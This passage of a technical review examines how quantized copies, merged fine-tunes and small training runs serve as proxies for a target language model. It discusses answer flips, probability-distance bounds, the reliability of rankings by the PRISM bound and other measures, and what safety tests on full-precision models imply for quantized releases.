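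*Chinese Decision* (2026) reports the same pattern on a larger scale, comparing 8-bit quantized copies of three small models with their originals on 307,900 decisions. Accuracy moved by at most 0.018 points, while 948 to 1,240 answers changed in each direction, from right to wrong and from wrong to right. Merging a LoRA into the base model's weights, which would change nothing in exact arithmetic, flipped more than half as many answers as quantization did.

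Flips matter most where a model's choices feed into something else, as with reward models, which score other models' answers. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, tested eight reward models at 4 bits on RewardBench, where the model has to prefer the better of two answers. Quantizing one with 1 billion weights changed 119 of its 2,985 preferences, 60 for the worse and 59 for the better, so its accuracy fell only from 88.41% to 88.38%. Across all the models and quantization methods in the main comparison, 1.1% to 12.3% of preferences changed. When six quantized reward models picked the best of 64 solutions to maths problems, the pick changed on 15% to 66% of problems, but the final answer changed on only 3% to 10%, because many solutions reach the same answer.

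*HiFA4* (2026), which proposes a 4-bit method for part of the model's computation, gives more weight to the correct answers a model loses than to those it gains, arguing that the gains are often luck. That seems right, but many of the lost answers were probably lucky too.

#### Why the flips cancel

Most flips happen on questions where the model gives its top two options almost equal probabilities. If those probabilities are well calibrated, the second option is right about as often as the first, so a flip is about as likely to raise the score as to lower it. A larger disturbance also flips answers to questions where the first option is much more likely to be right, and those flips mostly lower the score.

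The results for the 9B model fit this explanation. Its 8-bit copy flipped no answer to which the original gave a probability above 0.663, and its gains and losses were almost equal. The NVFP4 copy flipped answers with probabilities as high as 0.969 and had 769 losses and 472 gains. Questions on which the original's top probability was below 0.7 made up 16% of the set but accounted for 86% of the NVFP4 copy's flips and all of the 8-bit copy's.

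Shewale and colleagues turn this into a formula. The margin is the difference between the scores that a reward model gives to the two answers. If quantization adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to the margin, then

probability of a flip = Φ(−|margin| / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A preference with a margin of σ flips 16% of the time, and one with a margin of 2σ flips 2.3% of the time. In all 30 combinations of reward model and quantization method, the formula somewhat overestimated the number of flips, and at least 89% of the flips had margins below 2σ. The share of preferences with such small margins fell from 25% in a model with 0.6 billion weights to 7% in one with 8 billion, which explains why small models flip more. The formula is less reliable for ordinary language models that a prompt asks to choose between two answers. For one of these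 it predicted that 23.6% of preferences would flip, and 37.6% did.

Quantization may do more than add noise to the margins. Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama proposed that it shrinks all margins by roughly the same factor. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) tested this on a small decision model and found instead that margins fell by a roughly constant amount, with more noise at fewer bits. In both cases, answers with small margins flip first.

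For the same reason, a measure of distance between two models can predict how many answers will change without predicting whether the score will rise or fall. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, compared KL divergence with flips (answers that changed from right to wrong or the reverse) in quantized copies of two models. Among the copies of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B closest to the original, KL divergence had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with the number of flips. Its relation to the share of flips that were improvements was weak and varied by task.

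### A margin condition for single answers

The geometry behind the PRISM bound also gives a condition under which an answer can't flip. Lin and Sun's paper does not include this condition, but it follows from their setup in two steps.

Suppose the target and the proxy share a head, and token a has the highest logit under the target. Its lead over another token b is the dot product of the feature vector with h_a − h_b, the difference between the two tokens' weight vectors. If the features move, the lead changes by the dot product of that same difference with the movement. This can't exceed the length of h_a − h_b times the distance moved, and K_feat is the largest such length for any two tokens. So the answer stays the same if

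lead over the runner-up > K_feat × distance between the two feature vectors.

In the three-token example, the first token leads by 1, K_feat is 1.41 and the features move by 0.54. The product is 0.76, so the first token must stay on top. With the proxy's features and the target's head its lead is 0.3, so the movement used up most of what the condition allows. (If the heads differ too, one adds the head discrepancy, γ, for that question.)

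The condition is almost useless for a real model. δ is K_feat times the typical distance, so a question whose features move by that distance meets the condition only if its lead is greater than δ. The next table uses the values of δ that Lin and Sun measured on MMLU for copies of Llama-3.1-8B with an unchanged head. A lead of x logits means the top token is e^x times as probable as the runner-up.

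| Copy | δ, or lead needed | Top token must be more probable by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Other 16-bit format | 6.1 | 440 |
| 8-bit, bitsandbytes | 56.2 | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| 4-bit, GPTQ | 136.7 | 2 × 10⁵⁹ |

Even converting the model to another 16-bit format leaves an answer without a guarantee unless the model is extremely confident in it. For the 8-bit copy, practically no answer to an exam question would qualify. Replacing K_feat with the distance between the weight vectors of the actual answer options can make the condition easier to meet. But even if that distance were a tenth of K_feat, the 8-bit copy would still need a factor of about 275.

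Like δ, the condition assumes the worst direction of movement. A movement in an unrelated direction would typically change the lead by 1/64 of the maximum. For the 8-bit copy, this typical change is at most about 0.9 logits. An option with a probability of 0.7 leads any other by at least 0.85 logits, so a typical disturbance would mostly flip answers with probabilities below about 0.7. Blagojevich and Sunderland found most flips in this range, although in different models.

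As with the PRISM bound, checking the condition requires running both models, and anyone who has done that can simply compare their answers.

### Bounds on any score between 0 and 1

Another approach compares the two models' output probabilities instead of their losses. One such measure, total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to the same set of outputs. It is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all outputs.

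In the three-token example, the target's probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. With the proxy's features and the same head, they are 0.509, 0.377 and 0.114, so the total variation is 0.156. If each model samples its answer from these probabilities, their expected scores differ by at most 0.156 under any scoring rule that gives each answer a value between 0 and 1, whether it uses an answer key or a judge's rating. For a whole benchmark, the bound is the average total variation over the questions.

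Many benchmarks use only the model's most probable answer. Each model then always gives the same answer to a given question, so the total variation is 0 if the two models agree and 1 if they don't. Its average over the benchmark is the share of flips. For the 4-bit GGUF copy of Cloudflare's 27B model, this means accuracy can change by at most 3.2 points. The actual change was 0.02 points.

Two models can have the same average loss and give quite different answers, so a small risk gap doesn't imply a small total variation. A small KL divergence does imply it, because total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence (Pinsker's inequality). But KL divergence adds up over the tokens of an answer, so this bound is weak for long answers. In *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?*, Lu and Ni (2026) ran Qwen3-8B with the same weights but with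 the additions inside its calculations in a different order, which produced a KL divergence of 0.17 to 0.22 nats per 768-token text. Pinsker's inequality then allows any score to change by up to 29 to 33 points, even though most users wouldn't consider the model to have changed.

#### Integral probability boundaries

Total variation gives the same bound on the difference between the proxy's and target's scores, whatever the proxy's score is. With a total variation of 0.3, a proxy score of 50% puts the target between 20% and 80%, and a proxy score of 99% puts it between 69% and 100%. *Integral Probability Boundaries* (Kulynych and Asoodeh, 2026) replaces the single number with a curve that gives the highest possible target score for each proxy score.

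To find that maximum, suppose we can choose which outputs earn points, as long as the proxy's score stays fixed. We give points first to the outputs with the highest ratio of target probability to proxy probability, because they add the most to the target's score for each unit they add to the proxy's. We continue in descending order of this ratio until the proxy reaches its fixed score.

Statisticians use the same procedure to guess which of two sources produced an output. The likelihood-ratio test attributes an output to the target if the ratio is above some threshold. At each threshold, the test wrongly attributes some share of the proxy's outputs to the target and correctly attributes some share of the target's outputs. Plotting the second share against the first for every threshold gives the test's ROC curve. Kulynych and Asoodeh show that, for scores between 0 and 1, this curve is exactly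 the boundary. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test that wrongly attributes the same share of the proxy's outputs can correctly attribute a larger share of the target's, so no score can lie above the curve.

In their simplest example, developers validate a classifier on one population and use it on another. The accuracy within each of three groups stays the same, but the groups' sizes change.

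| Group | Share in validation | Share in use | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 |

The total variation is 0.3. If the classifier scored 0.5 in validation, the simple bound puts its accuracy in use between 0.2 and 0.8.

The score in use is highest if the classifier is always right on groups 3 and 2. Group 3 accounts for 0.1 of the validation score and contributes 0.4 in use, while group 2 accounts for 0.2 and contributes 0.2. The remaining 0.2 of the validation score must come from group 1, which contributes 0.2 × 0.57 = 0.11 in use. The upper limit is therefore 0.71. The same reasoning applied to the errors gives a lower limit of 0.29, so the interval narrows from [0.2, 0.8] to [0.29, 0.71].

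The improvement over the simple bound is much larger near the ends of the scale. If the classifier scored 0.99 in validation, its errors cover only 0.01 of that population. Even if they all fall in group 3, their share can grow at most fourfold, to 0.04, so the accuracy in use is at least 0.96, whereas the simple bound guarantees only 0.69.

#### Estimating the boundary for language models

A language model has far too many possible outputs to list, but the boundary can still be estimated from a sample. Kulynych and Asoodeh's algorithm has four steps:

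1. Have the proxy write n answers.
2. For each answer, compute the probability of the whole text under both models and divide the target's by the proxy's.
3. Sort the ratios from highest to lowest.
4. For each k from 1 to n, plot k/n against the sum of the k highest ratios, divided by the sum of all n.

With four answers and ratios of 2, 1, 0.6 and 0.4, the sum is 4, and the curve passes through (0.25, 0.5), (0.5, 0.75), (0.75, 0.9) and (1, 1). If the proxy scored 25%, the target could score at most 50%. The target processes the proxy's answers in a single pass under teacher forcing, but it doesn't generate any answers itself, and nobody has to grade the proxy's answers.

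Kulynych and Asoodeh tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The proxy was the model running at 16 bits in Hugging Face's transformers library. The three targets were the same model in the vLLM inference engine, an 8-bit copy and a 4-bit copy. The score was the share of harmful requests the model complied with, as classified by Claude Haiku 4.5. The requests were 200 each from HarmBench and StrongREJECT and 100 from JailbreakBench.

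The interval was fairly narrow when only the engine changed. On StrongREJECT, it stayed within 5 percentage points of the original rate, which is much better than one would expect from Pinsker's inequality. The intervals for the quantized copies were wide, but not always wider than necessary, since the 4-bit copy's actual rate on HarmBench was close to the lower limit. Kulynych and Asoodeh suggest treating a wide interval as a sign that the model needs a new audit.

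The intervals are estimates, and the guarantee behind them is weak at this sample size. If no ratio exceeds B, then with probability at least 1 − p, the error of a curve estimated from n answers is at most B × sqrt(2 ln(2/p) / n). With 200 answers, a B of 2 and a p of 5%, this bound is 38 percentage points, and reducing it to one point takes about 300,000 answers. In the experiment, Kulynych and Asoodeh capped the ratios only at e⁵⁰, so the formula gives no useful bound.

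Sampling from the proxy also misses outputs that only the target produces. If the target writes a certain kind of answer 5% of the time and the proxy practically never does, the sample will contain none of these answers, and the average ratio will tend towards 0.95 instead of 1. The last step of the algorithm hides this shortfall by rescaling the curve to end at 1. Users should therefore check the average ratio before rescaling, although with only a few hundred answers, noise could easily hide a gap of this size.

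### Rare failures

Suppose a proxy fails on 0.1% of prompts and the total variation distance between it and the target is 0.05. Under the simple bound, the target could fail on up to 5.1% of prompts, 51 times as often, because the entire difference could consist of added failures. But if no output is more than twice as likely under the target as under the proxy, the failure rate can at most double, to 0.2%.

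Kulynych and Asoodeh give a formula that covers both cases. For any factor c,

target's failure rate ≤ c × proxy's failure rate + excess(c),

where excess(c) is the total amount by which the target's probabilities exceed c times the proxy's. (Information theorists call this the hockeystick divergence.) With c = 1 the excess is the total variation, which gives the 5.1%. With c = 2 and no output more than twice as likely, the excess is zero, which gives the 0.2%. If a few outputs do pass the factor of two, with a total excess of 0.3%, the limit is 0.5%. The boundary is the lowest limit that any c provides.

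The largest ratio is known exactly in one practical case, best-of-N sampling, which has a model write N answers and returns the one that a reward model scores highest. No answer can become more than N times as likely this way. Kulynych and Asoodeh show that a failure rate of α can rise to at most 1 − (1 − α)^N, whichever reward model is used. With ten answers, a failure rate of 0.1% can rise to at most 1.0%. The total variation can be as high as 0.70, so the simple bound would limit the failure rate only to about 70%.

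For a quantized copy, nobody knows the largest ratio of its probability of giving an answer to the original model's, and for long answers it is probably large. If each token of a 512-token answer becomes just 1% more likely, the whole answer becomes 163 times as likely. Even if every ratio in a sample is below 2, the ratio could be much higher for the outputs that matter here, because a sample of 200 answers will usually contain no failure that occurs 0.1% of the time.

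#### Safety tests on a proxy

Suppose a developer tests the full-precision model and releases a 4-bit copy. If the tested model passes about 3,000 independent tests without a failure, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that it fails less than 0.1% of the time on such prompts. To apply that figure to the copy, the developer needs a limit on how much more likely any failure has become. Neither an unchanged benchmark score nor a small risk gap provides that limit.

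Some evidence suggests that quantization rarely creates new kinds of failure. In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026), a study of quantized agents, existing failures became more frequent and only 0.18% of failures were new. For example, quantization increased Gemma-4's existing tendency to call tools that did not exist. A developer can therefore learn from the full-precision model which failures to look for, but not how often they will occur in the quantized one.

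Harmful and helpful flips also need not balance when someone is trying to cause failures. Shewale and colleagues gave reward models 1,260 maths problems, each with one correct solution and three persuasive wrong ones. In the models below 8 billion weights, one simple 4-bit rounding method caused 146 harmful flips and 54 helpful ones. The effect depended on the method, and for another 4-bit format it reversed in a second family of models. A test on ordinary questions would not predict either result well.

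These bounds also apply only to the kind of prompt used to compare the two models. *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) tested Qwen3.6-27B at several levels of compression. At every level, the model refused about 98% of harmful requests and avoided biased answers on about 97% of ambiguous multiple-choice questions, but in open-ended writing, an independent judge found stereotypes in 24% to 27% of its answers.

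It is unclear whether compression makes this worse. The measured rate rose from 4.2% at 4 bits to 7.8% at 1 bit with a small judge model from the same family, while with the independent judge it was 23.8% at 4 bits and about 26.6% at both lower bit widths. The main problem is the choice of test, since the short-form checks would miss the stereotypes in the original model too. Comparing output probabilities on refusal prompts would not reveal them either, however closely the probabilities matched. A developer who needs to rule out failures at a rate of one in a thousand has to test the released copy itself, including on open-ended and adversarial prompts.

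## When a ranking of candidate proxies can be trusted

A developer with a dozen copies of one model often needs to know which is closest to the original. According to Nikolić and colleagues, people have published hundreds of GGUF copies of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B alone, and running a full benchmark on every one would be expensive. Lin and Sun recommend using the PRISM bound to rank copies, though it is far too loose to estimate a copy's risk gap. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the ranking is correct, because a copy with an upper limit of 50 nats could have a gap of 0.2 nats while another with a limit of 80 nats has a gap of only 0.1. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the ranking can be trusted.

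Whether a ranking can be trusted also depends on what "closest" means. Suppose the original has a loss of 1.00 nats, copy A has 1.05 and copy B has 0.92. Copy A has the smaller risk gap (0.05 compared with 0.08), but copy B has the lower loss. The risk gap is an absolute difference, so it doesn't show whether a copy is better or worse than the original.

Some quantized copies score better than their originals. In *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026), quantized copies of Vicuna-7B beat the base model on ARC and HellaSwag. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (2026), a comparison of GGUF formats for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, gives a 4-bit copy 55.01 on TruthfulQA and the 16-bit original 54.79, though a difference that small is probably luck. According to *REAL-Q* (2026), a small disturbance can lower a chat model's loss on ordinary text as easily as raise it, because the model's further training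 does not aim to minimize that loss. *REAL-Q* therefore judges copies mainly by KL divergence from the original. That is sensible if the copy has to behave like the original, but it does not help a developer who wants the best copy.

For that developer the target drops out of the comparison:

(R_A − R_T) − (R_B − R_T) = R_A − R_B.

To find the copy with the lower loss, one can run both copies on the same questions and never run the original.

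### When an order is certain

Suppose that a and b are estimates of two copies' risk gaps, and that they are off by at most e_A and e_B. The order of the true gaps is certain if

|a − b| > e_A + e_B.

Two proxies are ranked correctly if their estimated gaps differ by more than the sum of their error limits. If the estimates are 0.03 and 0.10 nats with limits of 0.02 and 0.04, the first gap is at most 0.05 and the second at least 0.06, so the order holds. If both limits were 0.04, the first gap could be 0.07 and the second 0.06, which would reverse the order. Estimates that fail this condition may still be in the right order.

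Error limits from a sample usually hold only with some probability. If two limits each hold with 95% probability, both hold with at least 90%. For 12 copies, a 99.6% probability for each limit is enough to be 95% sure of every comparison. The same condition applies to benchmark scores and to datasets ranked by small training runs.

The PRISM bound can never meet this condition because it gives no lower limit. For Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, the theorem puts the gap between 0 and 98 nats for the 4-bit GGUF copy and between 0 and 268 nats for the 2-bit copy. Any two such ranges overlap because they all start at zero, and tightening the upper bound would not change that.

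Direct measurement can separate two copies if their losses differ enough. Subtracting their losses question by question removes much of the variation from differences in question difficulty. If these differences in loss have a standard deviation of s over N questions, the 95% margin is 1.96 × s / √N. With an s of 0.5 nats, 512 questions give a margin of 0.043 nats. That is small enough to separate two copies whose losses differ by 0.056 nats, the difference between the measured gaps of two 4-bit Llama copies on MMLU. A third 4-bit copy differs from the second by only 0.012 nats, and separating those two would take about 7,000 questions.

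### How well the bound orders quantized copies

Lin and Sun tested the ranking on five benchmarks and seven models with about 8 billion weights each. Each model had about a dozen variants, most of them quantized copies. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the bound and the measured risk gap. The means in the last column are calculated from the rounded entries.

| Model | ARC | MMLU | SQuAD | TriviaQA | GSM8K | Mean |
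|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.53 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-8B-Instruct | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.53 | −0.02 | 0.58 |
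| Ministral-3-8B-Instruct | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

The headline mean of 0.875 covers only the models in the first two rows. The other five models average 0.76. The mean over all seven models ranges from 0.73 on GSM8K to 0.89 on TriviaQA.

The first version of the paper, from May 2026, reported a headline mean of 0.820. It also reported that adding the scale term to the shape term raised the correlation from 0.804 to 0.868, and that scale was the largest single contributor. In the later version, the same step lowers the correlation from 0.890 to 0.888. Differences of a few hundredths in these experiments are therefore weak evidence that one measure is better than another.

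The older similarity measures order the copies as well as the PRISM bound does, so someone who wants only a ranking has no reason to prefer the bound. CKA and SVCCA both reach 0.899 over the same ten combinations of model and benchmark, and a plain Procrustes distance reaches 0.898. The bound reaches 0.906 if it uses the best rotation instead of the identity. Lin and Sun made 18 comparisons between these older measures and versions of their own, and none showed a reliable difference. Their explanation is that the copies differ mainly in how far their features have moved, so any measure that grows with that movement gives nearly the same order.

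#### Counting bits

A simpler competitor is the number of bits, which one can read off the file name. The next table ranks the published variants by bit-width alone, with tied ranks for copies that have the same number of bits, and compares this with the bound. (The correlations for the bound differ slightly from those above because the published tables list one variant fewer per model than Lin and Sun counted.)

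| Benchmark | Llama, bit-width | Llama, bound | Qwen, bit-width | Qwen, bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| MMLU | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| SQuAD | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| TriviaQA | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| GSM8K | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Mean | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.81 |

Both methods average 0.85 over all ten combinations. Most of the bound's success therefore comes from ranking a 2-bit copy below an 8-bit one, which can be done without the bound.

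The bound would be more useful for choosing between copies of the same size. The ten combinations contain 55 pairs of copies with equal bit-width, and the bound orders 37 of them correctly, compared with the 27 or 28 expected from guessing. The feature alignment error, δ, orders 41 correctly on its own. The pairs overlap, so 55 overstates the amount of evidence, but the bound and δ do seem to provide some information beyond the bit count.

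Ranking candidate proxies by bit-width can also fail. In *The Illusion of Equivalency*, perplexity did not rise consistently as the number of bits fell, and the pattern varied with the model and the dataset.

### Where the order goes wrong

Three of Llama's 4-bit copies are ranked in exactly the reverse order on MMLU. NF4 and FP4 are number formats in bitsandbytes, and GPTQ is a method that adjusts some weights to compensate for rounding errors in others.

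| Copy | Bound (nats) | Measured gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| GPTQ | 137 | 0.142 |
| FP4 | 145 | 0.131 |
| NF4 | 155 | 0.075 |

None of these copies has a quantized head, so the error comes entirely from the feature part. The order of FP4 and GPTQ could be due to chance, but NF4's features moved the furthest, and its gap is only about half as large as the others'. A developer who used the bound to choose among the three would have picked the one with the largest gap.

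#### Noise floors

The correlation of −0.02 for Qwen3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K has a different cause, which is that the gaps average only 0.0036 nats and leave almost nothing to rank. Converting the model from one 16-bit format to another, without quantizing it, produces a gap of 0.0032 nats, and five of the eight quantized copies have smaller gaps than that. The FP4 copy, with a bound of 176 nats, has a gap of 0.0008 nats, while an 8-bit copy with a bound of 30 nats has a gap of 0.0058 nats.

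GSM8K is prone to this because its loss is an average over long worked solutions, in which most tokens are easy to predict from the earlier ones. The average gap over all seven models is 0.019 nats on GSM8K, compared with 0.07 to 0.16 on the other benchmarks.

This model's set of variants also goes no lower than 4 bits, so it lacks the badly damaged copies that are easiest to rank. That seems to matter little, because dropping the 2-bit and 3-bit copies of Llama-3.1-8B lowers its mean correlation on the published rows only from 0.89 to 0.85.

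Rounding error can also create a noise floor in the measure itself. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) quantized each of the 28 layers of a small Qwen model in turn and ranked the results by KL divergence. For copies of the model quantized entirely to 8 bits, rounding the logits to a coarser 16-bit format before the calculation made the reported divergence wrong by 31% to 124%. In one configuration, four of the eight layers picked for a mixed-precision model were wrong because of coarse arithmetic, which raised the model's true divergence on new text by about 10%. Perplexity barely changed, so checking it would not have revealed the error. The most common configuration resulted in the correct choice of layers.

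#### One copy can decide the correlation

DeepSeek's correlation on SQuAD is 0.52, mostly because of the 2-bit copy discussed earlier. That copy has the largest bound of the set but a gap of almost zero, probably because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. Without it, the correlation on the published rows is 0.90.

With only a dozen copies, such accidents strongly affect the measured correlation. If the 12 copies are treated as a random sample, a measured correlation of 0.875 is roughly compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.59 to 0.97. Averaging over benchmarks narrows this range less than averaging over independent samples would, because the same copies appear in every benchmark.

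#### Quantized and unquantized heads

Mixing copies with and without quantized heads also causes a ranking error. The head discrepancy, γ, adds about 86 nats to the MMLU bound for every Qwen GGUF copy with 6 bits or fewer, and nothing for the bitsandbytes copies. The 6-bit GGUF copy therefore has a higher bound than the NF4 copy (118 nats compared with 101), although NF4's gap is 12 times as large (0.108 compared with 0.009). Ranking by δ alone puts the two copies in the right order, at 32 and 101 nats.

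Lin and Sun attribute the low correlation for Qwen3-8B-Base on ARC to mixing GGUF copies with copies that have unquantized heads. As they point out, the bound ranks the copies with unquantized heads almost perfectly when the GGUF copies are excluded, but the published table includes only four of them. Among the six GGUF copies, the correlation is 0.54, barely above the 0.52 for the full set.

Ranking all ten variants by δ gives 0.72. Most of the remaining error comes from the 3-bit GGUF copy, which ranks second from last by δ but third by measured gap. The measured gaps of the GGUF copies follow an odd pattern on both multiple-choice benchmarks.

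| Copy of Qwen3-8B-Base | Gap on ARC (nats) | Gap on MMLU (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 5-bit | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 4-bit | 0.088 | 0.075 |
| 3-bit | 0.011 | 0.027 |
| 2-bit | 0.592 | 0.452 |

A change in the gap's sign would explain this. If mild quantization lowered the loss slightly and heavy quantization raised it, the 3-bit copy would lie near the point where the loss crosses the original's. The published tables contain only absolute gaps. Signed gaps would show whether the 3-bit copy is really one of the best proxies or has a small gap only because the sign changes near 3 bits.

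### Copies that are all close to the original

Developers mostly choose among copies that all look good. Nikolić and colleagues studied this case with 28 quantized copies of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B, a programming model. They compared each copy's KL divergence, measured on Wikipedia text, with its average score on benchmarks for programming, mathematics, tool use and following instructions. If KL divergence is a good proxy, the correlation should be negative, with larger divergences going with lower scores.

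| Copies | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Devstral-Small-2-24B |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.72 | −0.86 |
| Far from the original | −0.80 | −0.94 |
| Close to the original | 0.00 | −0.24 |

KL divergence identifies the damaged copies well, but among the others its correlation with the score disappears or becomes unreliable. The same result held for thirteen other versions of the measurement, including perplexity, longer texts and the share of positions where both models prefer the same token.

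Nikolić and colleagues drew the line between "close" and "far" copies where the correlation stopped being statistically significant, so this result partly follows from their definition. They therefore repeated the test on all copies that kept at least 99% of the original's average score, and found correlations of −0.07 and −0.23. But this selects copies with nearly equal scores, and the remaining differences may be mostly chance, which no measure could predict. The first test also included only 17 Qwen copies, so a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.5. KL divergence may therefore have some value for close copies, but a slightly smaller divergence is not a good reason to choose one over another.

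KL divergence does not help with single questions either. Nikolić and colleagues compared one Qwen copy with each of five others, using only the programming problems that exactly one of the two copies solved (163 to 190 per pair). The copy with the lower KL divergence on a problem was the one that solved it only 42% to 49% of the time.

Average loss separates close copies even less clearly. *ApexQuant* (2026) reports that several 4-bit methods differed by only 8% in perplexity, or about 0.08 nats, but by a factor of 3.5 in KL divergence. KL divergence can therefore rank such copies stably when loss can't. But the results of Nikolić and colleagues show that a stable ranking need not match the copies' benchmark scores.

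Benchmarks may also rank the candidates differently. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* found three 5-bit formats with the same perplexity, 7.43, compared with 7.32 for the original model, but their scores differed markedly on GSM8K and on IFEval, a test of following instructions. No single ranking of those quantized copies, from any measure, would be right for every task.

### Checkpoints from one fine-tuning run

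Lin and Sun also used the bound to rank checkpoints from LoRA fine-tuning by how far the loss on other benchmarks had moved. They saved Llama-3.1-8B every 25 steps up to step 300, in one run trained on TruthfulQA and another trained on BBQ. The mean correlation over both runs and five benchmarks was 0.831. It was 0.958 for the TruthfulQA run, which implies about 0.70 for the BBQ run.

The correlation is low where the loss stops changing. For Llama trained on BBQ and tested on SQuAD, the gap levelled off early and the correlation was about 0.30. For Qwen trained on BBQ, the gap on MMLU reached about 0.13 nats by step 75 and stayed between 0.11 and 0.13, so the later checkpoints differed only by noise. On TriviaQA, the gap was still only 0.0035 nats at the end. On both benchmarks, the correlation was weak or slightly negative.

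The high values are less impressive than they look because drift and forgetting both tend to grow during a run, so the step number might order the checkpoints almost as well. Comparing models trained on different data is harder, and the bound has already failed at it once. The two fine-tuned Llamas had nearly equal bounds on SQuAD, but their gaps differed by a factor of five.

### How many reference questions a ranking needs

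The bound's one clear advantage is that it needs very few questions. Lin and Sun computed several measures on small subsets of a 512-question reference set and checked how well each reproduced the order of the gaps on the full set. They tested 12 variants of Llama-3.1-8B and 11 of Qwen3-8B-Base, with three random draws of questions. The bound in this test uses the best rotation.

| Questions per benchmark | Llama, bound | Llama, CKA | Llama, SVCCA | Llama, measured gap | Qwen, measured gap |
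|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.932 | 0.903 | 0.083 | 0.795 | 0.755 |
| 32 | 0.931 | 0.932 | 0.821 | 0.825 | 0.878 |
| 128 | 0.933 | 0.934 | 0.894 | 0.934 | 0.928 |
| 512 | 0.932 | 0.931 | 0.941 | 1 | 1 |

(The two entries of 1 are true by definition, because the gap on all 512 questions is the quantity to be predicted.)

The bound orders Llama's variants much better than the measured gap does when both are computed from the same eight questions. This is probably because each feature vector has 4,096 entries and quantization disturbs nearly all of them, so even a few vectors are enough to estimate the size of the disturbance. The loss, however, depends on the probability of one token, which can rise on one question and fall on the next.

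Using more questions doesn't improve the bound, because its errors come from what it measures, not from the sample of questions. The measured gap does improve with more questions, and it matches the bound on Llama at 128. On Qwen, the measured gap already scores 0.878 with 32 questions, while the bound scores 0.827 with either 8 or 512. The test slightly favours the measured gap, because the smaller question sets are subsets of the full set and share its sampling noise.

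SVCCA fails with eight MMLU questions because they supply only eight answer tokens. The method finds weighted combinations of features that correlate, and when there are fewer tokens than features, it can always find perfect correlations. Eight GSM8K questions supply about 815 answer tokens, and SVCCA works at every size on that benchmark. It is therefore better to state a requirement for reference data in answer tokens than in questions.

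For Qwen, even the advantage at eight questions is doubtful, because counting bits needs no questions and averaged 0.84 in the main experiment.

### What scoring costs

All of these measures are fast to compute because they use teacher forcing. In the timing test described earlier, Lin and Sun needed 8.9 seconds for scoring and 556.7 seconds for generation on 256 GSM8K problems. At that rate, an original and 12 variants would take about two minutes to score, compared with about two hours for generation.

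Part of this ratio of 63 comes from text length. The model wrote 53,457 tokens, about twice the 26,341 in the reference answers, so generation was about 31 times slower per token. The ratio would have been larger without the limit of 1,024 tokens per solution, which cut off 34 of the 256 solutions. But the test processed only four problems at a time and used no specialised inference software. Generation gains more from large batches than scoring does, so I expect a well-run server would narrow the difference.

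The saving comes from teacher forcing, not the bound, because the same pass also yields the measured gap. At this speed, going from 8 to 128 GSM8K questions would add only about four seconds per model. Few developers who can run the models would need to use so few questions that the bound does better than the measured gap, unless correct answers are hard to get.

### Conditions for trusting an order

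1. The developer has decided whether the best copy is the one that changed least, has the lowest loss or has the highest benchmark score, and keeps the sign of every difference.
2. All candidates have run on the same questions with the same inference engine.
3. The differences between candidates exceed the noise floor, which one can estimate by restarting the server or converting the original to another 16-bit format. Smaller differences count as ties.
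4. The measure does better than bit-width. A fair test is whether it can order copies with the same number of bits.
5. Copies with quantized heads are not competing with copies without them on the full bound. For a mixed set, δ or the hybrid model's loss is a better basis.
6. The conclusion survives the removal of any single candidate.
7. The reference set suits the measure. The bound and CKA can work with as few as eight questions, while the measured gap needs somewhere between 32 and 128 to match the bound.
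8. The two leading candidates differ by more than the sum of their error limits. If they don't, the developer has to test both on the task that matters, or accept that either will do.

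## Small training runs as proxies for large ones

To choose training data for a large model that does not exist yet, a developer can train a small model on each candidate dataset and hope that the datasets would rank in the same order for a large model. The PRISM bound can't help with this choice.

Decision accuracy is the share of dataset pairs for which results from the small models correctly predict which dataset gives the better large model. Guessing gets 50%. With 25 datasets there are 300 pairs, so a decision accuracy of 80% means 60 wrong choices. Like Spearman correlation, decision accuracy ignores how large the differences between datasets are.

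### The DataDecide baseline

For *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models to measure how well small models predict the ranking of training datasets at a larger size. They used 25 datasets and 14 model sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds for each combination. The datasets include well-known collections of web text, such as C4 and FineWeb, and variants with different filtering or mixing. The correct ranking is based on the 1-billion-parameter models' average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks.

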